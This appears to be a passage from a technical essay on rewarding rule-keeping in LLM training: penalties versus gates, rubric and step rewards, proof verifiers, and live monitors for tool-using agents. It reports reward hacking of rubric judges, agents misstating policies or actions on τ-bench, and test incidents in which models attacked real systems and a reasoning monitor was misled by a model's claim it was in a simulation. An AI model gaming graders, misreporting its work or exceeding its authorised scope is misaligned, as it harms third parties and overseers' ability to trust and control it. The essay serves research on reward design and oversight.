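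Setlur and colleagues' training method is partly of this one-step kind. It gives each step $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, which counts the prover's advantage for that step but not for later ones. Counting the later ones too would only rescale the outcome reward, so the method has to leave them out to add any information, but then the invariance guarantee no longer applies. With $\alpha = 1$, the left turn would score 1 and the right turn 7/6 for an agent that already makes the best final choice.

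Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers whose advantages don't conflict too much with the model's own. In their experiments, the model being trained soon became stronger than the provers, but fixed scores from them kept helping.

### Penalties and gates

To change which policy is best, the reward has to depend on legitimacy in a way that doesn't cancel out. Let $v$ be the number of steps in a trajectory that violate the standard. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each violation, while a gate cancels the reward if there is any violation at all:

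$$R_{\text{penalty}} = R - \lambda v, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } v = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } v > 0. \end{cases}$$

In the booking case, with the original success rates, they have these effects:

| Reward | Return from skipping the check | Return from asking | Preferred step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.60 | Skip |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Skip |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Ask |
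| Gate | 0 | 0.60 | Ask |

Any penalty below 0.3 leaves the improper step ahead. *OptArgus* (2026), which is about errors in mathematical models of business problems, describes a rule softened into a penalty as "may violate if you pay enough". *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a general version of the 0.3 threshold for convex problems. The penalty must exceed the extra return the agent would gain if the rule were loosened slightly, per unit of loosening. Above that level, maximising the penalised reward gives exactly the best policy that keeps the rule. But the threshold depends on the success rates. If the identity system becomes unreliable and asking succeeds only 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.7 and a penalty of 0.5 no longer works.

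A gate doesn't need such a number, but it has two weaknesses. Once the agent has skipped the check, its reward is 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to avoid a second violation. And if the proper route cannot succeed because the customer has no proof of identity, a correct refusal and a forbidden change both earn 0. A large enough penalty would make the forbidden change score lower than the refusal.

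*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) combines a gate with a preference that breaks this tie. It counts the tool calls that a company's rules would deny, given the facts available at each call. One version keeps only successful trajectories with no such call, and another prefers a clean trajectory to one with violations on the same task. A comparison model learned from all successful trajectories, including 71 with a call the rules would deny. In 26 of those, the user had requested the forbidden change, and the rest contained an action an attacker had planted.

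Gates can also leave the agent without feedback, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent skips the check nine times in ten. With a gate, an attempt gets a reward above 0 only if the agent does the check and then succeeds, which happens 6% of the time. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 61% chance that all of them get 0 and the agent learns nothing. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of a gate, the chance that all eight get the same reward is 19%.

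*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gets around this with a gate that gives partial credit. It trains models to predict past events without using anything learned after a cutoff date. Models have an incentive to break this rule because knowing the result makes their predictions look better. If any attempt in a group uses later information, every attempt in that group is scored only on how many of its claims do so, with a reward of 1 for none, 0.61 for one, and less for more. Accuracy counts only when no attempt in the group uses later information. Training reduced the share of leaked information from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, so even a strict gate didn't produce an agent that always keeps the rule.

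Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue for penalties because software can often detect a bad move reliably, while judging progress is hard. Their rule engine evaluates each action and the situation before it, subtracting $\lambda$ for a violation and adding a credit for meeting an obligation, such as completing a required check. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks with shell commands, a small model's violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model succeeded only about one time in ten with or without the penalty, so this is weak evidence about capable agents. On simpler simulated tasks, including customer service, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept a high success rate while violations fell to almost none.

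A penalty for breaking rules, used alone, teaches an agent to do nothing, because doing nothing breaks no rules. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run. Rewarding every legitimate step can instead encourage unnecessary steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay finishing. Li and Shi's credit is safer because the agent earns it for meeting an obligation, so asking for the same proof twice earns no extra credit.

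### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has caught every violation. Now suppose it catches a share $d$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of proper steps, and that neither kind of mistake depends on whether the task succeeds. With a penalty, asking beats skipping if

$$0.6 - \lambda f > 0.9 - \lambda d, \qquad \text{that is, if } \lambda > \frac{0.3}{d - f} \text{ and } d > f.$$

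With a gate, it does so if

$$0.6\,(1-f) > 0.9\,(1-d).$$

The gate fails with a grader that never raises a false alarm but misses 70% of violations, because skipping still earns 0.63. A penalty above 1 would work with the same grader. But if a grader does raise false alarms, too large a penalty makes asking worth less than 0, and the agent does better by doing nothing.

Agrawal and colleagues tested graders on mathematical steps. The table applies the error rates of two of those graders to the booking case, to show how much the kind of mistake matters. A penalty works here if the agent prefers asking to both skipping and doing nothing.

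| Grader with these error rates | Violations caught | Proper steps flagged | Penalties that work | Under the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 30.7% | 4.6% | 1.15 to 13.0 | Skipping earns 0.62, asking 0.57 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.9% | 47.7% | 1.15 to 1.26 | Skipping earns 0.23, asking 0.31 |

With the lenient grader, the gate fails but a wide range of penalties works. With the harsh grader, the gate works but a penalty works only within a very narrow range. A large penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer who trusts the grader's flags but expects it to miss many bad steps, and a gate is better when the grader raises many false alarms.

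*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training in which the reward depends only on an unreliable grader's verdict. Performance improves if the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones, and worsens if it passes bad answers more often. The same condition, $d > f$, is necessary but not sufficient in the booking case, because the improper step also starts with a higher chance of success.

*ToolRLA* (2026) subtracts 10 for breaking a compliance rule, while the rest of its reward adds up to at most 3. If the checker never raised false alarms, the average penalty for a violation would exceed the largest possible gain even if the checker missed two-thirds of violations. *ToolRLA* also multiplies the parts of its correctness score, so a wrong tool name reduces that score to zero however good the other parts are.

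The assumption that the grader's mistakes don't depend on whether the trajectory succeeds probably overstates how well the gate works. A gate has to catch violations in successful trajectories, and graders trained on rollouts miss many more errors when the final answer is right. Training makes this worse because the agent can learn to use a form of violation that the grader always misses, and $d$ then falls towards zero for the violations that remain. At that point, raising the penalty doesn't help. For this reason, Li and Shi warn that if a learned judge scores compliance, the agent will just game the judge instead.

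### Would a complete outcome measure be enough?

One could object that the booking agent's outcome test is simply incomplete and that, with a better one, nobody would need a separate legitimacy score. The argument has four premises:

1. Whatever makes a step improper is a harm, a risk of harm or a broken rule.
2. A reward can depend on anything that happens in a trajectory, so it can count all of these at their proper cost.
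3. The expected return after a step then includes every cost that the step brings.
4. A step that is worth taking after all its costs is not improper.

A grader therefore needs only the expected-return score, and any disagreement between the two scores comes from a bad measure of outcomes.

A reward can count broken rules by including a penalty for them. The telescoping result also applies to this new reward, so advantages computed from it lead to the policy that best balances success against violations. The objection is largely right about what an agent should maximise.

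But someone or something still has to detect the impropriety. A developer could count only actual harm, such as changes made for impostors, but the airline may never find out which callers were impostors. The developer could instead count every skipped check, but then a grader has to compare the step with the rule and with what the agent knew at the time. That is how a legitimacy score works, so the complete measure would contain the legitimacy score and could not replace it.

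The most doubtful premise is that a step is not improper if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Anyone who sees rules only as a means to good results may accept it. If breaking a rule carries a penalty of 0.5 and following it lowers the chance of success by 0.7, they would say the agent should break the rule. An airline has good reason to disagree. An agent that breaks rules whenever its estimates favour doing so is only as reliable as those estimates, and its incentive to break a rule is strongest when the rule is hardest to keep. A developer can add a gate so that success can't make up for a violation, but this makes legitimacy a condition of reward instead of one factor weighed against success.

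Even a perfect measure of outcomes would give some sound steps low scores, because the score would still be a forecast. Suppose the booking agent asks for identification, as it should, but later charges a fee without consent in half of the conversations that would otherwise succeed. If a gate gives those conversations a return of 0, the expected return from asking falls from 0.6 to 0.3, though asking is still correct. The lower score would mislead a reviewer who wants to know which step was wrong, but it need not mislead a learner that maximises the whole return, since skipping the check earns 0.

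## Experiments that reward sound reasoning as well as right answers

An outcome reward pays the same for every right answer, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. How much harm this does depends on how often unsound reasoning succeeds. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning as well as answers. Let $p$ be the share of a model's solutions that are soundly reasoned, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning ends on the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group of attempts, GRPO gives the two kinds of solution these average advantages:

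$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more common. In line with this, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers produced solutions that were both right and soundly reasoned more often than the model it started from, with a smaller language model as the judge.

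The condition usually holds in mathematics but fails in the booking case, where the improper step succeeds more often. Even in mathematics, the formulas describe only an average, so flawed solutions that reach the right answer still earn the full reward.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers kept coming from flawed reasoning. This is compatible with what Wen and colleagues found. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%.

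When Ding, Zhang and colleagues scored flawed right answers as wrong, the model ended up more accurate but improved more slowly at first. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a sound right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed right answer 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of that 0 changes as the average rises over training. In a group with two sound solutions, one flawed right one and five wrong ones, the average is −0.375, and training encourages the flawed solution. With five sound, one flawed and two wrong, the average is +0.375, and training discourages it. FAPO lowered the share of flawed right answers and raised accuracy on competition problems.

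Models trained on outcome rewards can also write reasoning that is largely unrelated to their answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of automatically checked tasks, including puzzles. They cut its reasoning short at each point to see how much the probability of its answer changed. They also gave the reasoning to another model, with and without the question, to see whether it reached the same answer both times. Over training, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient on its own in 17. Adding both measures to the reward fixed this without reducing accuracy. But an invalid argument could still score well on both, because they measure only faithfulness and completeness.

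### Six kinds of right answer by wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined the flaws in these solutions more closely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on final answers alone and collected four solutions from it for each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed an initial list of flaws, and four human annotators then checked and classified the solutions.

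| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declaring a rule true for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct $x = 1003$ after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
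| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which is true but unproved | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. A teacher might forgive a missing check that $x$ isn't 0, but a miracle step leaves out the argument entirely.

In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because every two rounds bring the point back to where it was.

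To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with a miracle step and 63% for problems with other flaws. Blind guessing can't explain this, because answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the sources, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised answers before this training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

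The researchers also tested leading models of the time on 32 problems for which every right answer from the small model had been flawed. Human annotators found flaws in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The problems were chosen because they invite bad reasoning, so these aren't general error rates. o4-mini also wrote so tersely that annotators sometimes couldn't follow it. Still, the flaws were of the same kinds as the small model's. On one problem, for example, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero.

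### Replacing the answer check with a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, with instructions to accept any valid method and to require explicit links between steps. Gemini also marked sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to reproduce its marks. The policy's reward was this model's mark for the whole solution.

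The result was tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reaches the right answer. Verified Pass@1024 also requires Gemini to rate that attempt's reasoning as sound.

| Reward in training | Pass@1024 | Verified Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The rubric reward more than doubled the verified score and raised the ordinary one by 26 points, so the model's working improved without making its answers less accurate. Part of the gain may come from Gemini rather than the rubrics, because the reward model's scores reflected the stronger model's judgement of each solution. The researchers didn't test Gemini as a direct grader without rubrics, which would have cost far more.

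Gemini's role as judge of the results is a smaller worry. It passed only 9 of the 304 solutions that human annotators marked as flawed, though it rejected 93 of the 555 they marked as sound. Over 1,024 attempts, even a few wrongly passed solutions can make a problem count as solved. But eight of the nine came from the outcome-trained model, so these errors probably don't explain the rubric's lead.

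The same human check showed a more modest drop in the share of right answers with flawed solutions. Annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers (38%) from the outcome-trained model and 153 of 457 (33%) from the rubric-trained one. In this sample, the rubric reward added sound solutions but left the number of flawed ones almost unchanged.

The mix of flaws did change. On Gemini's count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. But the count excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them. It therefore misses flaws that the reward didn't penalize, and there were some, since 17.6% of the right answers that the reward model gave full marks were unsound.

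Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. On the reflected-point problem, for instance, the rubric-trained model gave the proper argument, that two rounds cancel out, but then got a coordinate wrong in an unnecessary final check. Its solutions were longer, which gave it more chances to make such slips. Counting them the same as miracle steps understates the improvement.

### Giving each step its own reward

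A single mark for a whole solution still rewards or penalizes every step equally. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this gives a step the wrong mark. They had a language model judge each step of 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In solutions with right answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong but would be rewarded. In solutions with wrong answers, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct but would be penalized.

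These figures apply to a single outcome reward spread over all the steps. They are not error rates for rollout-based scores, which can rate a good step highly even when the solution containing it fails. The second figure may also be somewhat generous because the judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows properly from an earlier mistake could pass.

To reward steps separately, Xie, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 problems several times, compare its right and wrong solutions, and write a short rubric for that problem. Some rubric items describe a necessary step, some a common mistake, and some an especially good idea. During training, a judge decides which items apply to a solution and which step each one belongs to. Items for necessary steps and good ideas add to that step's score, and items for mistakes subtract from it.

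The method then normalises twice. Let $r_i$ be the outcome reward of attempt $i$, which also includes a small part for correct formatting, and let $d_{i,k}$ be the rubric score of its step $k$. The text of that step gets the advantage

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those of the rubric scores for step $k$.

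Suppose two of four attempts at the baker's problem reach the right answer, but one of those two has a false second step. The outcome part is +1 for the right attempts and −1 for the wrong ones. If the other three second steps are equally good, the rubric part is −1.73 for the false step and +0.58 for each of the others. The false step's total is therefore −0.73, even though its attempt reached the right answer. A good second step in a failing attempt gets −0.42 instead of −1, so it is still penalized, but less.

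The comparison is by position, so one solver's second step is judged against another's even if the two steps do different things. The rubric also rewards expected steps and clever ideas, so it isn't a pure standard of soundness. Its items about mistakes are the closest to a legitimacy score, and training with only those items did nearly as well as training with all of them (72.0% average accuracy against 72.5%).

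| Reward in training | Average accuracy, 8B model | Average accuracy, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answers (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks. For the larger model, nearly all the gain over a single rubric score came from two benchmarks where it answered each problem only once. On the two AIME sets, with 32 attempts per problem, the gain was less than one point.

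The researchers also report a "faithful reasoning rate", the share of solutions that have a right answer and no wrong step. Despite the name, it measures soundness, not faithfulness. On AIME 2025, the rate was 34.5% (10 of 29 solutions) with one rubric score per solution and 46.7% (14 of 30) with step scores. The number of right answers with a wrong step fell from two to zero. These counts are too small to show much, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on final answers alone.

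Normalising the step scores was essential. Without it, items that every attempt satisfied still earned large rewards, the model learned to collect them all by putting all its reasoning into one long "Step 1", and average accuracy fell to 56.8%. Keeping the outcome and rubric parts of the reward separate mattered much less. When the researchers merged them before assigning the reward to steps, accuracy was 72.1%.

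The case is weaker outside mathematics. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller model to write code, with unit tests as the outcome reward. Step scores beat outcome rewards alone by 1.9 points on one benchmark and by 0.2 points or less on two others, but did 0.7 points worse on the fourth.

### How models game a rubric

Language models give most of the legitimacy scores in these experiments, so training can lead to reward hacking, where the agent gets a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want.

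A rubric that gives credit for checking one's work can encourage endless checking. Xie, Zhao and colleagues counted an AIME solution as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated its step headings or duplicated many paragraphs. With one rubric score per solution, 48.1% of rollouts looped, compared with 26.5% with step scores. In one looping solution, the model corrected itself 63 times and ran out of space before answering.

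The rubric can't be the only cause of the looping, because the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its rollouts. But the untrained model averaged only 0.9 self-corrections per solution, compared with 25.4 after training with a single rubric score and 14.8 with step scores. After training, the loops looked like diligent checking rather than plain repetition. Without figures for a model trained only on final answers, it's hard to tell how much of this change came from the rubric.

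Rewarding steps can make reasoning worse even when the steps are checked mechanically. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded on final answers. But on the 45 problems for which they assessed the reasoning, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. It wrote many more steps than it needed and often contradicted itself. They say in the abstract that step rewards produce more valid reasoning, but these figures show the opposite. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%, with 61.1% accuracy. The model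 and the sample of problems are small, so these results suggest a risk but don't establish a general pattern.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias towards things like length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$. Since nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference between the two could just mean that one is more lenient, but a growing difference is a sign of hacking.

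Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of comparison for open-ended questions in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the rubric items that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were similar to the weak judge's. The most common was marking an item as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements.

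Better judging didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The researchers compared the original model with the one trained on medicine using the strong judge. Frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Under a rubric like this, a booking agent could earn credit for writing that it had checked the customer's identity even if it hadn't.

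Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They show the model the rubric, let it answer, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but this likelihood stopped improving at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could stop training there.

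Other remedies change the rubric. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of it at each update, so the policy does not train on a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts.

### Rewards for rigorous proofs

A proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so its reward has to depend on the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for flaws it had invented.

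Their remedy was a second model that checked whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score. The verifier's reward became the product of this model's rating and the accuracy of the score, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The second model's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

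The model that writes proofs also has to assess them, because it had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. If $R_Y$ is the proof's score and $R_Z$ measures how accurate and well justified the self-assessment is, a properly formatted response earns

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z.$$

A model that submits a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it describes the proof's faults fully and accurately, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. It gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

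Human experts marked the final proofs, so this is the best-checked result of its kind. With a lot of computation for search and revision, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding rigour, because there is no comparable model trained on outcomes.

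The writer and the verifier may also miss the same errors, since Shao and colleagues started each from versions of the other. In the last two rounds of training, they labelled new proofs automatically, counting a proof as correct if repeated checks confirmed no flaw. A proof with an error that the verifier always misses would then be treated as an example of good work. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

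*LeanPRM* relies less on a model's judgment. Each proof labelled correct in its training data has a formal version that Lean accepts, and a language model only has to confirm that the written steps match the formal ones. The training set contains 10,264 proofs. Extending the method beyond mathematics would require another subject whose reasoning a proof checker can check.

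## Judging and monitoring agents that act through tools

Steps taken through tools have effects at once, whereas a flawed proof does no harm until someone relies on it, and its writer can cross out the bad line. In one run that Cao and colleagues analysed, a model told a simulated airline customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's consent and then charged their gift card $209. A real airline could refund that charge if someone noticed it, but it could not undo the disclosure if an agent read out a stranger's travel plans.

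Cao and colleagues divide an agent's steps into reads, writes and communications. Only writes change the database, so a test that checks the final database can't detect harm done by reads or communications. Suppose the booking agent opens the wrong person's booking, reads out the flight times, notices the mistake and then serves the right customer correctly. The chance of success falls and then recovers, as it does when a solver corrects a multiplication error, but the other person's privacy has still been breached.

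This weakens the argument behind AgentPRM that a wrong click on a website does little harm because the agent can press "back". It also makes expected success harder to estimate. Rollouts from a line of algebra only take some computation, but running eight from a payment means making eight payments, unless the developer has a faithful simulation of the shop, the bank and the customer.

A live monitor has to decide before the tool call runs, so it has only the record so far, $h_t$, and the proposed action, $a_t$, while a grader that reads the record afterwards can also see the outcome. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live monitor that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

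### Forecasting harm or checking permission

With that information, a monitor can estimate how much harm the action would do, or it can check whether the agent is allowed to take it. A forecast-based monitor blocks the action if

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid h_t, a_t) \times \text{cost of the harm} > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that the developer picks. A permission-based monitor blocks it if it fails the standard, $S(h_t, a_t) = 0$. The forecast concerns harm rather than success, but like an expected-success score it is a guess about what will follow.

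Suppose again that 2% of the airline's callers are impostors, that every impostor does the same amount of harm, and that the forecast-based monitor blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of causing that harm. It then allows every booking change made without an identity check, because each has only a 2% chance of causing harm. Out of 10,000 such changes, about 200 are made for impostors. A permission-based monitor blocks all 10,000 until the agent has asked for identification.

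Suppose an identified customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and mentions that they will fly the next day instead. The agent has just seen that the next day's flights are full. It asks for confirmation, gets it and cancels. If the airline's rules require only identification and confirmation, a permission-based monitor would flag nothing, while a good forecaster would predict that the customer will lose both the money and the trip.

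Both kinds of monitor have failed in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Each test asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the add-on software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

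Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor relied on this claim to forecast that the attack would do no real harm.

The newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. It probably helped that a check for unexpected internet access works whether or not the agent thinks the internet is simulated. But the company built these monitors to catch this kind of escape, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch other violations.

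A permission check based on the written instructions would also have worked poorly, because they didn't specify which systems the model could attack. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so specifying the scope more clearly would have helped the agent as well as a monitor.

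### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In March 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed Procedure-Aware Evaluation for finished conversations. Its core is four integrity checks, each comparing two parts of the record. The failures in the table come from runs that earned full marks on τ-bench.

| Check | What it compares | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the company's rules | Changing a flight's destination from LaGuardia to JFK, which the rules forbid |
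| Policy faithfulness | What the agent tells the customer about the rules and the rules themselves | Inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does and its tool calls | Agreeing to transfer the customer to a person and not doing so |
| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reports and what its tools returned | Giving a departure time of 5 pm for a flight that leaves at 11 pm |

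Each check gives a conversation 1 if every step passes and 0 if any step fails. Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered their questions. If $U$ is the benchmark's own verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gated verdict is

$$U' = U \cdot I_{\text{compliance}} \cdot I_{\text{policy}} \cdot I_{\text{execution}} \cdot I_{\text{data}} \cdot I_{\text{wishes}} \cdot I_{\text{questions}}.$$

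A corrupt success is a conversation with $U = 1$ and $U' = 0$.

The researchers ran three models from the second half of 2025 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 simulated the customers. GPT-5 was the judge and was given the company's rules, the expected solution and the whole transcript.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Success rate after the gate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
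|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, the gate reverses the order of two models. Mistral beats Kimi by 7 points on outcomes but loses by 11 once violations count, so a shop choosing by outcomes alone would pick the model that breaks its rules more. The gate lowers consistency scores even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without any violations on only 24%. Neither of the other models got above 6% on that measure in either domain.

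These models are now old, and the gate is strict. An agent that commits a gradable slip in 2% of its steps fails the gate in about 26% of 15-step conversations, which is close to GPT-5's rate. A high share of corrupt successes therefore doesn't mean that most steps are improper.

In the airline conversations, forbidden or unauthorised actions made up a minority of the agents' violations (35% for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral). Misstatements of rules or data made up 65% of Kimi's violations and 55% of Mistral's. Some of these misstatements were minor, such as telling a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be modified but not that the cabin can be upgraded.

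Others could do real damage. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run got full marks because the benchmark required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. The colleague would have had good reason to think the agent had verified the claim.

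### Errors by the judge and by the benchmark

Cao and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. In 215 of 238 cases where the judge flagged unnecessary or forbidden actions, they found actions that were not on the benchmark's list of expected ones. They checked 150 other verdicts by hand and agreed with 134. They also read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had called corrupt successes and confirmed 124. Removing the seven false alarms would lower GPT-5's share of corrupt successes on airline tasks from 27% to 25%, and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%.

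The reading of all flagged conversations covered only the airline tasks, while the reversal happened in retail. The reversal is still fairly robust, because for the two models to tie, more than a fifth of the judge's flags against Mistral's retail successes would have to be wrong, and none of those against Kimi's.

All three tests started from violations that the judge had flagged. They can't show how many it missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own conversations and had the best results. If it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes, reading only the flagged conversations would not reveal the problem.

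The human reading can also be wrong. On one task, a customer asks to add travel insurance to an existing booking. The researchers judged that GPT-5 correctly refused because customers can't add insurance after booking. But in Mistral's run on the same task, they listed much the same statement as a violation because they found no such restriction in the rules. This inconsistency doesn't affect either run's overall verdict, but it shows how easily a grader can misread a rulebook.

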